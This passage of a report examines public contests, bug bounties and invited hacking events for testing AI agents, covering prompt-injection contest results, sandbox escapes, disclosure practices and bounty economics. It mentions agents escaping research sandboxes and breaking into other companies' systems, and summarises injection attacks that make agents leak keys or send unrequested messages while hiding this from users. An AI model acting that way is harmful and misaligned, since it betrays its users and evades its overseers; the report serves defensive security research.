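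Publicity conflicted with security on 3 October, when Rauch confirmed the zero-day eleven days before Linux's maintainers merged a fix. Firerun praised him for going public "instead of burying it", as some companies would have done. But his post named no affected versions and offered no patch, so customers could do little with it, while would-be attackers learned that there was a hole to look for. The damage was probably small, because Yibelo was also talking publicly about the escape and Rauch had pointed to the wrong component. A developer with a similar result could wait for the fix and lose only a few days of attention.

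However, the contest led to the repair of a critical flaw in software that most of the cloud industry uses. That is a substantial benefit for a reported $50,000 plus the unknown cost of Vercel's staff time, and most of the benefit went to companies that contributed nothing. Vercel also kept its promise to publish the findings. Its report, out by 15 October, acknowledged that its production hosts had leaked memory, which a company interested only in advertising would have preferred to leave out.

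Vercel could have commissioned the same search privately. That would have avoided the confused headlines and might have given other cloud providers longer to prepare. But Vercel would have had to guess that pwn.ai was the firm to hire, and pay for the work even if the firm found nothing.

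## Public contests that attack what agents do

Trend Micro and AWS, rather than the developers, paid for attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin. Both developers have been much more willing to pay the public to attack how agents behave, which Pwn2Own's rules mostly exclude. Gray Swan usually hosts these contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public challenges since September 2024, with 147 models tested and more than $1 million paid in prizes.

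Entrants in these contests message an agent directly or plant text in something it will read, and they win if the agent does something its instructions forbid.

### The 2025 contest and its successors

Gray Swan and AISI held a public contest to attack AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the results. The contest covered 22 models, some not yet public, from eight companies. The models worked as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep each patient's records private from other patients.

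Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. Entrants got every model to break its rules in every scenario. Text planted in outside material worked in 27 percent of sessions, compared with 6 percent for direct messages.

Many of the attacks also worked on other models. An attack that beat a robust model tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. Gray Swan picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. This was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which nobody had attacked in the contest.

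Those models are now several generations old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later Gray Swan contest, in which entrants faced 13 newer models and a harder task. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. The 464 entrants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Gray Swan's challenge of November 2026, they ranged from 0.3 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

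In all three contests, people broke every model they attacked. The figures don't form a trend, because the tasks, models and entrants were different each time.

Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks carried over mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

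### Why developers pay for these contests

Anthropic proposed the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and Meta helped develop its scenarios. The developers' reasons for preferring this kind of contest must be inferred, mostly from how the contests work.

One likely reason is that targets for a behavioural contest are easy to supply. The developer gives Gray Swan access to a model, and Gray Swan builds a simulated inbox or repository for it to work in. Entrants never have access to real customers' data, and the developer doesn't have to build a copy of its research environment. Vercel, by contrast, had to let outsiders attack the machines its customers were using.

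The developers also get a large supply of new attacks that they can't easily produce themselves. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues that fixed tests give "a false sense of security" because the attacks in them never adapt to the defence. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes much the same case. Unlike Gray Swan, CAISI doesn't make money from this argument. Some of the models in these contests are unreleased, so their developers can act on the results before launch.

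I suspect embarrassment matters too. When every model fails, the developer whose model fails least can advertise the result, and the others are less embarrassed because they didn't fail alone. Developers already quote Gray Swan's tests in their own publications. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* counts 11 recent system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) that name the company as an evaluator. A developer whose sandbox fails in a public contest has no such comparison to make the news coverage less damaging.

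The preference is less clear at Google and Meta than at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has paid for browser, kernel and virtual machine escapes for years, and Meta was a partner in Pwn2Own in 2025. Still, neither company set up those programmes to test whether an AI agent could escape containment.

### The relaunch of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a prompt injection challenge called IPI Black. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Anthropic and three other AI companies provided $300,000 in prize money. Gray Swan's *Latest News* called this the "largest-ever prize pool", though two months earlier Vercel had advertised a maximum more than three times as large.

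The Arena's rules require a human to operate each agent. They bar anyone caught ignoring an agent that has strayed from its task to do something it shouldn't, both from that contest and from later ones. This is a sensible rule for an event that lets thousands of strangers try to make agents misbehave, given that unattended agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer.

A behavioural contest therefore needs its own containment. Gray Swan invites the public to attack the agents, but uses its own staff and outside testers to test the sandboxes around them. Fredrikson told Kahn that these testers try to escape from the simulated environments, and that the company watches for signs that an agent has found a zero-day and got out.

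The earlier contest is the best guide to who receives the findings. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. AISI and CAISI received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model. Gray Swan also publishes success rates for each model, but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them.

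This division protects each developer's secrets, but it also keeps useful attacks from other developers. Anthropic's rivals did not receive the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, which were the ones most likely to work on their own models. OpenAI and Google would probably have learned more from those 44 attacks than from hundreds that had beaten a weaker model. AISI and CAISI hold the full set and could warn the other developers. CAISI says it will use the data to improve its own tests and to advise on future contests.

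### What Microsoft gained by publishing everything

Microsoft was far more open with LLMail-Inject, a contest it ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Entrants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user hadn't asked for. They knew which defences they faced, so they could adapt their attacks. Four teams split a small prize pool of $10,000, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024).

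The contest drew 839 people, who made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different prompts. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released all of them under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them. Each record shows which team sent the prompt, when, and how far the attack got.

Those details turned out to matter. A raw success rate is a poor way to compare defences, because teams often perfected an attack on one and then reused it on others. With the full history, Abdelnabi and colleagues could instead work out what share of teams eventually beat each defence. In the hardest scenario, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the results were:

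| Defence | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier | 60% |
| A language model acting as judge | 32% |
| All the defences together | 17% |

In the first phase, successful teams needed an average of 89 tries to get past Prompt Shield and 506 to get past the judge. The judge was also the most expensive defence to run.

The researchers then replayed the recorded attacks against the detectors. Combined, the detectors caught up to 99.8 percent of the first-phase attacks that had got the assistant to call its email tool. That figure can't be compared directly with the 17 percent of teams that got through, because a team needed only one success in hundreds of tries and could adjust each try to what it had just learned. Recorded attacks can't adjust, so they can rule out a weak defence, but a defence that stops all of them may still fail against an attacker who keeps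 trying and adjusting.

Microsoft also used the first phase to prepare for the second, by blocking known attacks and updating its detectors. The success rate fell from 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent, and nobody got past all the defences protecting the OpenAI model. The second phase also used fewer scenarios and attracted far fewer new entrants, which may explain some of the fall.

Abdelnabi and colleagues judged the release safe because every attack had the same narrow goal in a simulated email program, so an attacker would have to rework it for a real target. Because the data is this narrow, they also advise against training models directly on it. Entrants had agreed to publication when they signed up, so Microsoft avoided a dispute over who owned the attacks.

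### Scoring thousands of successes

Prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack in the 2025 contest and less than $5 in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Pwn2Own Berlin paid at least $10,000 for every working coding agent exploit, even if the flaw was already known.

Much of this gap comes from how organisers count. Before totalling the 8,648 successes, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, they found 63 near-copies of one template, all from the same person, that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. ZDI would probably have counted the 63 as one discovery and paid for the other 62 as collisions, if at all.

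The prize rules therefore affect what a contest finds. Paying for the total number of successes, as the 2025 contest partly did, encourages entrants to reuse a good attack everywhere. This helps measure how widely an attack works, but is less useful for finding new ones. The same contest also paid for being the first to break a model, which gave entrants some reason to try different attacks.

Judging is also harder. Someone who escapes to the host can prove it by reading a secret planted there, but someone has to interpret an agent's reply to decide whether it misled the user. Dziemian and colleagues used software to check the agent's actions and a language model to score its reply from 0 to 10. In 2025, entrants could appeal automated verdicts to human experts at AISI and its American counterpart.

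An attack correctly judged successful may fail when repeated. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. During the contest, they had tested each attack only once per model because there were so many. Google's kernel programme pays a bonus for exploits that work at least 90 percent of the time, and a behavioural contest would need many repeat runs to apply such a rule. Without repeat runs, a developer learns more from the success rate over thousands of attempts than from any single success. With escapes, a developer would learn very little from a rate of one in sixty but could see from the one escape exactly what to fix.

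### Repair and publication

Linux's maintainers responded to PwnEscape by adding a check in five places. A developer whose agent falls for a planted instruction has no equivalent line of code to change. It can train the model on the attack or add a filter, but these only make similar attacks less likely to work. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout their contest, which suggests that a developer could collect attacks for a long time without finding them all. The models stayed the same during the contest, so this doesn't show that retraining is useless.

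Escapes usually have a cause in a particular piece of software, and whoever maintains it can fix it for everyone who uses it, whereas retraining Claude doesn't protect GPT. The difference isn't absolute, because AIR's leak in Vercel's firewall had no obvious fix and the flaws in Codex may have been variations on one idea.

Partly for this reason, Dziemian and colleagues recommend limits outside the model, such as restricting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted material. Suppose one in 200 attempts to make the shop's agent upload customer records succeeds. A firewall that allows connections only to the destinations the job needs would probably block that upload. The 0.5 percent rate for Claude Opus 4.5 probably overstates the danger to a real shop, because entrants could see the agent's whole conversation and Gray Swan had asked for the usual filters to be switched off. A developer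 can still use the success rate to estimate how often it will have to rely on containment.

Publication also carries different risks. An escape technique loses most of its value to criminals once cloud companies and other users have installed the fix. There is no comparable point at which a behavioural attack stops being useful, and it may work on a competitor's model or on next year's. That supports Gray Swan's decision to hold back the strongest attacks. However, a single behavioural attack is worth less to a criminal than a working escape, because it may fail when tried again and thousands of others exist. Organisers can also design a contest so that its attacks are safe to release, as Microsoft did by giving entrants a harmless goal in a made-up inbox. This is much harder with an escape contest on a real product, because a technique that breaks out of the test sandbox will usually work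 on every other copy of it.

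## Private bounties and invited hacking events

A developer that tests its sandbox privately mostly avoids the publication problem, because only its staff and a few testers learn the technique. It can also let those testers into systems it would never open to strangers, so a security firm working inside its network may have far better access than any contest entrant. Many private programmes offer only the first benefit. Someone who reports a flaw through a bounty, for example, has to keep the finding confidential but usually has no more access than any other customer.

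### What insiders can test

If OpenAI had hired a security firm in the spring of 2026 and given it a map of the research network and an account inside one of the sandboxes, the firm could have asked on its first morning which machines near the sandboxes could reach the internet. The list would have included the package server that the agents later used, and the firm could have recommended cutting the server's internet connection without finding a zero-day. Vercel's contest, by contrast, paid nothing for weaknesses that entrants found only by analysing code.

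Testers with the source code can read how a barrier works instead of guessing from its behaviour. This helps them a lot with a proxy or scheduling system that exists only inside one company, but only a little with Linux, Firecracker or the library behind Anthropic's Claude Code sandbox, because that code is already public.

Invited testers can also try a system before customers depend on it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty that gave participants early access to a new filter against jailbreaks, with rewards of up to $25,000. Early access matters even more for containment, because a developer needs to know whether its sandbox will contain a new model before it lets the model run code. Few developers would give the public an unreleased model to test this.

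Private arrangements can also give testers more time and direct contact with the developer's engineers. A contest entrant may spend months on a flaw and learn on stage that the maker already knew about it, which an engineer could have told them over chat in the first week. Contests tend to end before the flaws are fixed, whereas Apollo Research got to attack Anthropic's automated reviewer again after Anthropic had strengthened it. The second round is probably the most useful part of such an arrangement, because a fix can fail too.

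OpenAI had already hired insiders of this kind. Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that the security firm SpecterOps was simulating attacks on the company's corporate, cloud and production environments. He does not mention the research environment from which agents later attacked Hugging Face. Perhaps nobody asked SpecterOps to test it, or perhaps the firm tested it and missed the route. Either way, inside access helps a developer only with the systems it thinks to include, and in 2026 the developers had misjudged which systems were dangerous.

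### Live events at Google and Microsoft

The best published figures on invited testing come from two companies that fly researchers in to attack their products. Google held four invitation-only events, called bugSWAT, in 2025. Microsoft's event, Zero Day Quest, began the same year.

| Event | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products, Tokyo, April 2025 | more than 70 | more than $400,000 |
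| Google, cloud, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | 130 | $1,600,000 |
| Google, Las Vegas, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 |
| Google, mixed targets, Mexico City, October 2025 | 107 | $566,000 |
| Microsoft, Zero Day Quest 2025 | more than 600 | more than $1,600,000 |
| Microsoft, Zero Day Quest 2026 | almost 700 | $2,300,000 |

By Google's figures, the four bugSWAT events accounted for about a sixth of its bounty payments that year. The cloud event paid about $12,000 per report, roughly twice as much as the others. Google doesn't explain the difference, but it may pay more for flaws in cloud services because they can expose many customers at once.

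The Tokyo event looks productive next to Google's standing bounty. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google had paid a little over $430,000 for flaws in AI products over about two years when it opened a separate bounty for them later in 2025. Nearly all of that money came from Tokyo if the total includes the event, and if it doesn't, the event alone paid about as much as two years of ordinary reports. Bonuses may account for part of the Tokyo payout, so the difference in the number of serious flaws was probably smaller than the difference in money.

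Zero Day Quest is only partly private. For the 2026 edition, anyone could submit flaws in Microsoft's cloud and AI products between 4 August and 4 October 2025, and SecurityWeek reports a 50 percent bonus for the most serious flaws. Microsoft then invited up to 45 people to its headquarters in Redmond the following spring, and paid for their flights up to a limit. They qualified through their earnings in the open round or serious findings in the previous year. This selection was less exclusive than that for Pwn2Own in Cork, because a newcomer could qualify with two months' work.

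Microsoft gave its guests a good deal of help. According to its *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025), they worked on CTF challenges in Microsoft products and held technical discussions with the security teams, and nearly 100 researchers attended training, some of it from the company's AI red team. However, Microsoft publishes only a combined total for the open round and the live event, so readers can't tell from its figures how much the invitations added.

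Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2026* (2026) reports that the almost 700 submissions in 2026 led to fixes for more than 80 high-impact vulnerabilities. Even if all of the $2.3 million Microsoft paid out went to those, it paid less than $29,000 for each. A month later, Pwn2Own Berlin paid an average of $28,000 per zero-day. The targets were very different, but these figures don't suggest that a company pays much more or less by inviting hackers. Like the hosts of public contests, Microsoft also paid out much less than it advertised, which was $5 million according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest*.

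Some of the findings concerned the isolation between cloud customers, which Vercel's contest also tested. Microsoft says that many weaknesses in identity checks or in this isolation could have let a problem spread from a test account to other customers if an attacker had combined them with other flaws. Researchers had to demonstrate this without touching anyone else's data. Yibelo faced the same limit on Vercel's machines, so inviting the testers doesn't remove it.

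The event's rules also show that invited participants can have much less access than insiders. Microsoft forbade them to extract configuration files, system logs, training code or model weights, to use any credentials that weren't their own, or to run automated tests that produced excessive traffic. These limits are reasonable for a live service with paying customers. But an AI developer that copied the event would get skilled people and good conversations without the inside view that makes private testing attractive, and would have to grant that separately.

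### What the AI developers' bounties cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run standing bounties that cover their agents. None of these programmes is organised around escapes, so whether an escape qualifies for a reward depends on how the programme describes what it pays for.

Anthropic's is the easiest to check. Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 covers vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code and leaves out jailbreaks. Escapes from Claude Code's sandbox can qualify, since Anthropic thanked a bounty participant for reporting one in February 2026. However, several clauses narrow the offer:

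- Reports of ways round Claude Code's permission prompt will probably count as duplicates while Anthropic works on a broader fix.
- Products in beta or "research preview" rank as non-core for their first month.
- So do flaws in the tools that run Claude automatically on GitHub, unless they affect a core product.
- A report that only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation earns $100, at the company's discretion.

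The policy's text doesn't name a top reward. The exclusion for new products is understandable, because early versions have many faults that the engineers already plan to fix. But it also gives researchers less reason to look at an agent in the weeks when outsiders have examined it least.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced short campaigns in November 2026 that pay bonuses for testing newly launched features. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or Codex, now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one earns up to $100,000, which was already the maximum, but bonuses for clear reports and loyal researchers can bring the total to $172,000. The larger change was to rewards for medium, high and critical flaws, where the midpoints of the ranges more than quadrupled on average.

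OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and topped up any bounty it had awarded in the previous 30 days. This back pay is a sensible precaution against the hoarding that led Google to abandon Pwnium, but it doesn't remove the incentive to save an exploit for Pwn2Own. The contest in Cork offered $40,000 for Codex, more than the base bounty for an ordinary critical flaw, so an entrant with a finished exploit might still earn more there.

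OpenAI's separate safety bounty covers attacks that hijack an agent and pays less, with a top reward of $7,500 according to Quinn. A researcher who gets Codex to misuse its access can therefore expect a much smaller reward than one who finds a serious flaw in its code, even if the victim loses the same files.

Google pays for reports of AI vulnerabilities according to the harm an attack could do. SecurityWeek reports a top base reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship Google product, which bonuses can raise to $30,000. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists the coding agent Jules among the products covered. An escape that did such damage would presumably qualify, but $30,000 is far less than the $250,000 Google offers for escaping a virtual machine through KVM.

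Confidentiality terms matter as much as money. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell anyone else even that a vulnerability exists until it gives them written permission. Anthropic says in its policy that it supports the right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no deadline apart from a reference to HackerOne's guidelines. ZDI, by contrast, gives makers 90 days. Anthropic does promise never to stop a researcher from reporting a similar flaw to another company. That promise is valuable because AI developers build similar agents and tend to make the same mistakes.

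None of these bounties puts a tester inside a research environment. OpenAI is relying on its staff and partners for that. On 2 November 2026 it announced plans for its next internal "security sprint", in which researchers from the company Cathedral will join OpenAI's teams in using its models to attack its defences. This comes closest to the best version of the insider arrangement, with strong models, inside knowledge and engineers on hand to make repairs, but it includes only outsiders whom OpenAI has chosen.

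### Vulnerabilities that users did not hear about

The main objection to private testing is that the developer can pay for a report of a flaw and fix it without telling its customers that they were at risk. Something close to this happened several times in 2025 and 2026.

In October 2025 Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported to Anthropic that outsiders could hijack Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed changes to a repository. They could make it reveal passwords and keys by planting instructions in text it would read. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then confirmed similar attacks on Google's Gemini CLI Action and on Copilot Agent, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. These behavioural attacks did not involve breaking a sandbox, but keys stolen this way are as useful to an attacker as keys stolen by breaking one.

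Anthropic rated the problem 9.4 out of 10 for severity and awarded $100 in November. Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 the following March. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies had issued a public advisory or a CVE number by mid-April 2026. A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue, and companies use software to check their installed programs against that catalogue.

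Suppose the online shop's programmer set up one of these tools in the autumn and kept it at that version, as programmers often do so that an update can't break their work. The shop's security scanner has no CVE to match, so it reports nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* makes this point, and adds that a security team has nothing to track without an advisory. The programmer doesn't know to update the tool, and no one at the shop knows to check whether a stranger has already taken its keys, or to replace them. Guan told Lyons that he knew "for sure" that some users were still on a vulnerable version.

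Anthropic had added a warning to its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, and Google added further protective instructions to its agent. None of the three replied to Lyons's questions.

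There is some reason not to issue CVEs for these attacks. A CVE normally describes a defect that a particular version repairs, and no version of any agent is immune to planted instructions. If every successful prompt injection got a number, the catalogue would fill up with entries that nobody could mark as fixed. This is a weaker reason for not publishing advisories. A company that thinks a tool is unsafe on untrusted text can use an advisory to warn the people already using it, while a line added to the documentation mostly reaches people who are about to install it.

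### The hole in Claude Code's network sandbox

Two flaws in the network sandbox that Anthropic released for Claude Code on 20 October 2025 were ordinary software defects with ordinary fixes, so the excuse doesn't apply to them.

One of the flaws could leave the sandbox blocking nothing when users had set it to block all outgoing traffic. Anthropic fixed it on 26 November, and it received a CVE number under the name of the underlying software library. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, that he had asked for one under Claude Code's name and Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". That makes technical sense, but few Claude Code users would recognise the library's name. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* quotes Guan's complaint that an affected team had "no way to know the sandbox was effectively off" and got no notice afterwards.

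The other flaw, under some settings, let code in the sandbox reach destinations outside the user's permitted list. The flaw was present from the sandbox's release until the spring. Guan reported it through the bounty on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate. The company said that its own staff had already found the flaw, recorded the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Anthropic issued no CVE and did not mention the flaw in the release notes.

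Anthropic replied to the charge of secrecy that "anyone can view" the change in the repository. The change is public, but hardly any customers read a library's change history, while people looking for holes to exploit have a strong reason to. Attackers are therefore likely to find out before users do. Guan does not dispute Anthropic's dates. He argues that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none, because its users think they are protected, and that companies can reasonably differ over CVE numbers but not over whether to tell users about a hole.

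Automatic updates are a better defence. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users probably had the fix within days, and few may remain on old versions, though nobody has published a figure. But an update only protects users from the time it is installed. A team that kept customer records on a machine with the faulty sandbox would want to check several months of past traffic, and it would need to know about the flaw to do so.

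Anthropic does sometimes disclose escapes. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, covers the Claude Code escape of February 2026. It lists the affected versions (those before 2.1.2) and rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. CVELogic's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's thanks to the person who reported the flaw and its assurance that automatic updates had delivered the fix. An advisory like this gives users what they need to act. The inconsistency may be worse than it seems, because customers who have seen Anthropic announce one escape could easily take silence to mean that there hasn't been another. Anthropic has since hired a head of vulnerability disclosure, so its practice may become more consistent.

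### How private testing compares

Private testing gives clearly better access to the research environments that failed in the summer of 2026, because a developer can let a trusted firm into them without building a copy. The advantage is modest for a product such as Codex.

Like a public contest, a standing bounty is open to people the developer wouldn't have thought to invite. Many useful findings come from such people. Researchers at Accomplish AI discovered that Claude Cowork could get out of its virtual machine on Macs and read sensitive files, including cloud credentials. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) reports that about 500,000 users were exposed before Anthropic dealt with the problem, but it is an AI-written summary that doesn't explain the count. An invited event would have missed this problem unless Accomplish AI had been invited. However,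 open offers are becoming harder to run. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after receiving a flood of AI-written reports.

The record on speed is mixed. Anthropic shipped the fix for the second sandbox flaw four days after writing it, and Google was as quick after its public contests in 2012 and 2013. Anthropic did much less well with the hijacked review tool. Six months after reporting the flaw, Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had removed one of the commands the attack relied on, but that the approach would still work in principle. As with Vercel's two contests, speed seems to depend mostly on whether the developer owns the faulty part and knows how to repair it. A contest adds some pressure through its audience and, at Pwn2Own, through a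 deadline. A developer could set itself the same deadline for private reports, and Anthropic's policy would be fairer to researchers if it included one.

Private testing is the worst option for informing the public, but much of the secrecy is the developer's choice. Microsoft promises CVE numbers for critical issues found at Zero Day Quest and encourages researchers to publish once it has dealt with a flaw. An AI developer could do the same for every serious escape, and an advisory can list the affected versions and dates without describing the technique. However, the company decides what is serious. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, treated the attack on its agent as a design limitation and so told users nothing. Customers also can't ask about private tests that the developer never mentions, whereas they know when a public contest has taken place and can ask about the results.

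## Prizes, entry rules and what an unbroken sandbox proves

When customers ask how a public contest went, they usually hear how much the organiser paid and how many findings came in. Dividing the amount paid by the number of findings gives a rough cost per finding. The table does this for the programmes closest to an escape contest. For contrast, it includes an ordinary standing bounty, with figures from *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company Sophos' account of its own programme.

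| Host and programme | Target | Top prize | Total paid | Findings | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDI, Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 | Browsers, virtual machines, servers, AI software | $250,000 for an escape | $1,078,750 | 28 zero-days | $38,500 |
| ZDI, Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Similar, plus coding agents | $200,000 (largest paid) | $1,298,250 | 47 zero-days | $27,600 |
| Coding agents only, Berlin 2026 | Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, Claude Desktop | $40,000 | $205,000 | 10 working exploits, 5 of them collisions | $20,500 |
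| ZDI, Pwn2Own Cork 2026 | Phones, home devices, AI software, coding agents | $300,000 | $1,262,000 | 98 zero-days | $12,900 |
| Google, kCTF to June 2023 | Linux kernel | $133,000 | $1,800,000 | 42 exploits | $43,000 |
| Vercel, December 2025 | Web firewall | $50,000 | over $1,000,000 | 20 techniques | about $50,000 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | MicroVM and network firewall | $50,000 | $50,000 reported for one finding | at least 1 | unclear |
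| Microsoft, Zero Day Quest 2026 | Cloud and AI products | $5,000,000 pool | $2,300,000 | more than 80 high-impact flaws | under $29,000 |
| Sophos, since December 2017 | Its own security products | $80,000 | $599,695 | 1,343 paid flaws | $450 |

A low cost per finding may just mean that the targets were easy. The cost per finding was lower in Cork than in Berlin, but in Cork Trend Micro was offering $20,000 for breaking into a printer or a smart ring. Top prizes are also a poor guide to what people earn. Sophos offered up to $80,000 in 2025 for a flaw in its Windows security software, but the most it paid for one was $2,000.

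Some organisers count "reports", which are not confirmed findings. Sophos received 7,091 submissions and paid for 19 percent of them. Microsoft's payments average about $3,300 across its almost 700 submissions, but that average is a poor estimate of the price of a serious flaw. Google's 42 kernel exploits worked, but some used flaws that were already public. None of the figures in the table include the organiser's staff time.

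### Higher prizes or more hunters

A developer with a fixed budget could offer a few large prizes or try to attract more people. Economists and computer scientists have studied this choice for ordinary bounties, though not yet for escapes from agent sandboxes.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190. The rewarded reports accounted for 28 percent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent in Firefox's. SecurityWeek gives the daily cost as $485 for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for one developer on a browser security team.

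Google paid far more bounties for Chrome than Mozilla did for Firefox, with the same money. According to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*, Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google paid between $500 and $10,000, and about $1,000 on average. The chance of a big reward may have attracted people to Chrome even though most of them earned little. But Firefox also had many more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to its architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pay scale.

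The best-known argument for recruiting more people comes from *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), which analysed 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. In its fitted curve, the number of flaws a programme had paid for rose with the number of enrolled hunters to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had paid for about 2.1 times as many flaws.

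For an individual hunter, by contrast, the expected payoff from one programme fell with each successive flaw. The total reward grew, but the chance of finding that many flaws fell faster. On the fitted figures, the expected payoff at the tenth flaw was about 35 percent of the payoff at the first. Maillart and colleagues think each hunter finds the flaws that their particular skills and habits reveal, and then does better to move to another programme. Raising the reward to keep the same people searching becomes expensive, and may fail if they have nothing left to find. This is a correlation, though. A programme with many easy flaws will attract many hunters, which would produce much the same curve.

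*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) tried to measure the effect of pay more directly. It used more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes from 2014 to 2020, and statistical methods meant to separate pay from other reasons a programme might attract reports. At the median, paying 10 percent more brought only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies believe small bounties are enough. The more important limitation is that the data didn't record each flaw's severity, so a trivial bug counted as much as a disastrous one.

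Severity matters a great deal. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its top reward for flaws in its online services, from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, and checked the result against two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same. The data covered 957 flaws reported by 487 people.

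The total number of flaws per month rose by about 37 percent, though the tests didn't firmly establish that the money caused the rise. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the average reward for them went from about $5,100 to $13,000. The response was weaker for flaws rated high or critical, which rose by 55 percent while pay for them more than tripled. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few who joined after rewards increased were unusually productive. The size of the effect is uncertain because the findings come from Google's own researchers and there were few exceptional reports.

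These results can be reconciled if, as Wang and colleagues suggest, most reporters find flaws incidentally and don't respond much to higher pay, while a small group of professionals do. Escaping a microVM is work for those professionals, so a developer that wants escapes should pay well for them. A developer that wants a broad check of its coding agent would do better to attract more people with moderate rewards. The $15,000 earnings requirement in Cork suits the search for escapes better than the broad check.

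There is also evidence that outsiders tend to find different types of flaws than a company's staff. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, compared more than 31,000 security reports on Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome) and Firefox, and found that the difference was significant. Outsiders' findings also differed from the flaws that attackers exploited, so a bounty may lead to fixes for many flaws that no attacker would have used.

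Atefi and colleagues found that other people later rediscovered only about 4 to 12 percent of flaws, depending on the browser and version. Five collisions among ten working exploits against coding agents in Berlin is high by comparison, perhaps because these products are new and everyone starts with the obvious parts.

### What an escape is worth elsewhere

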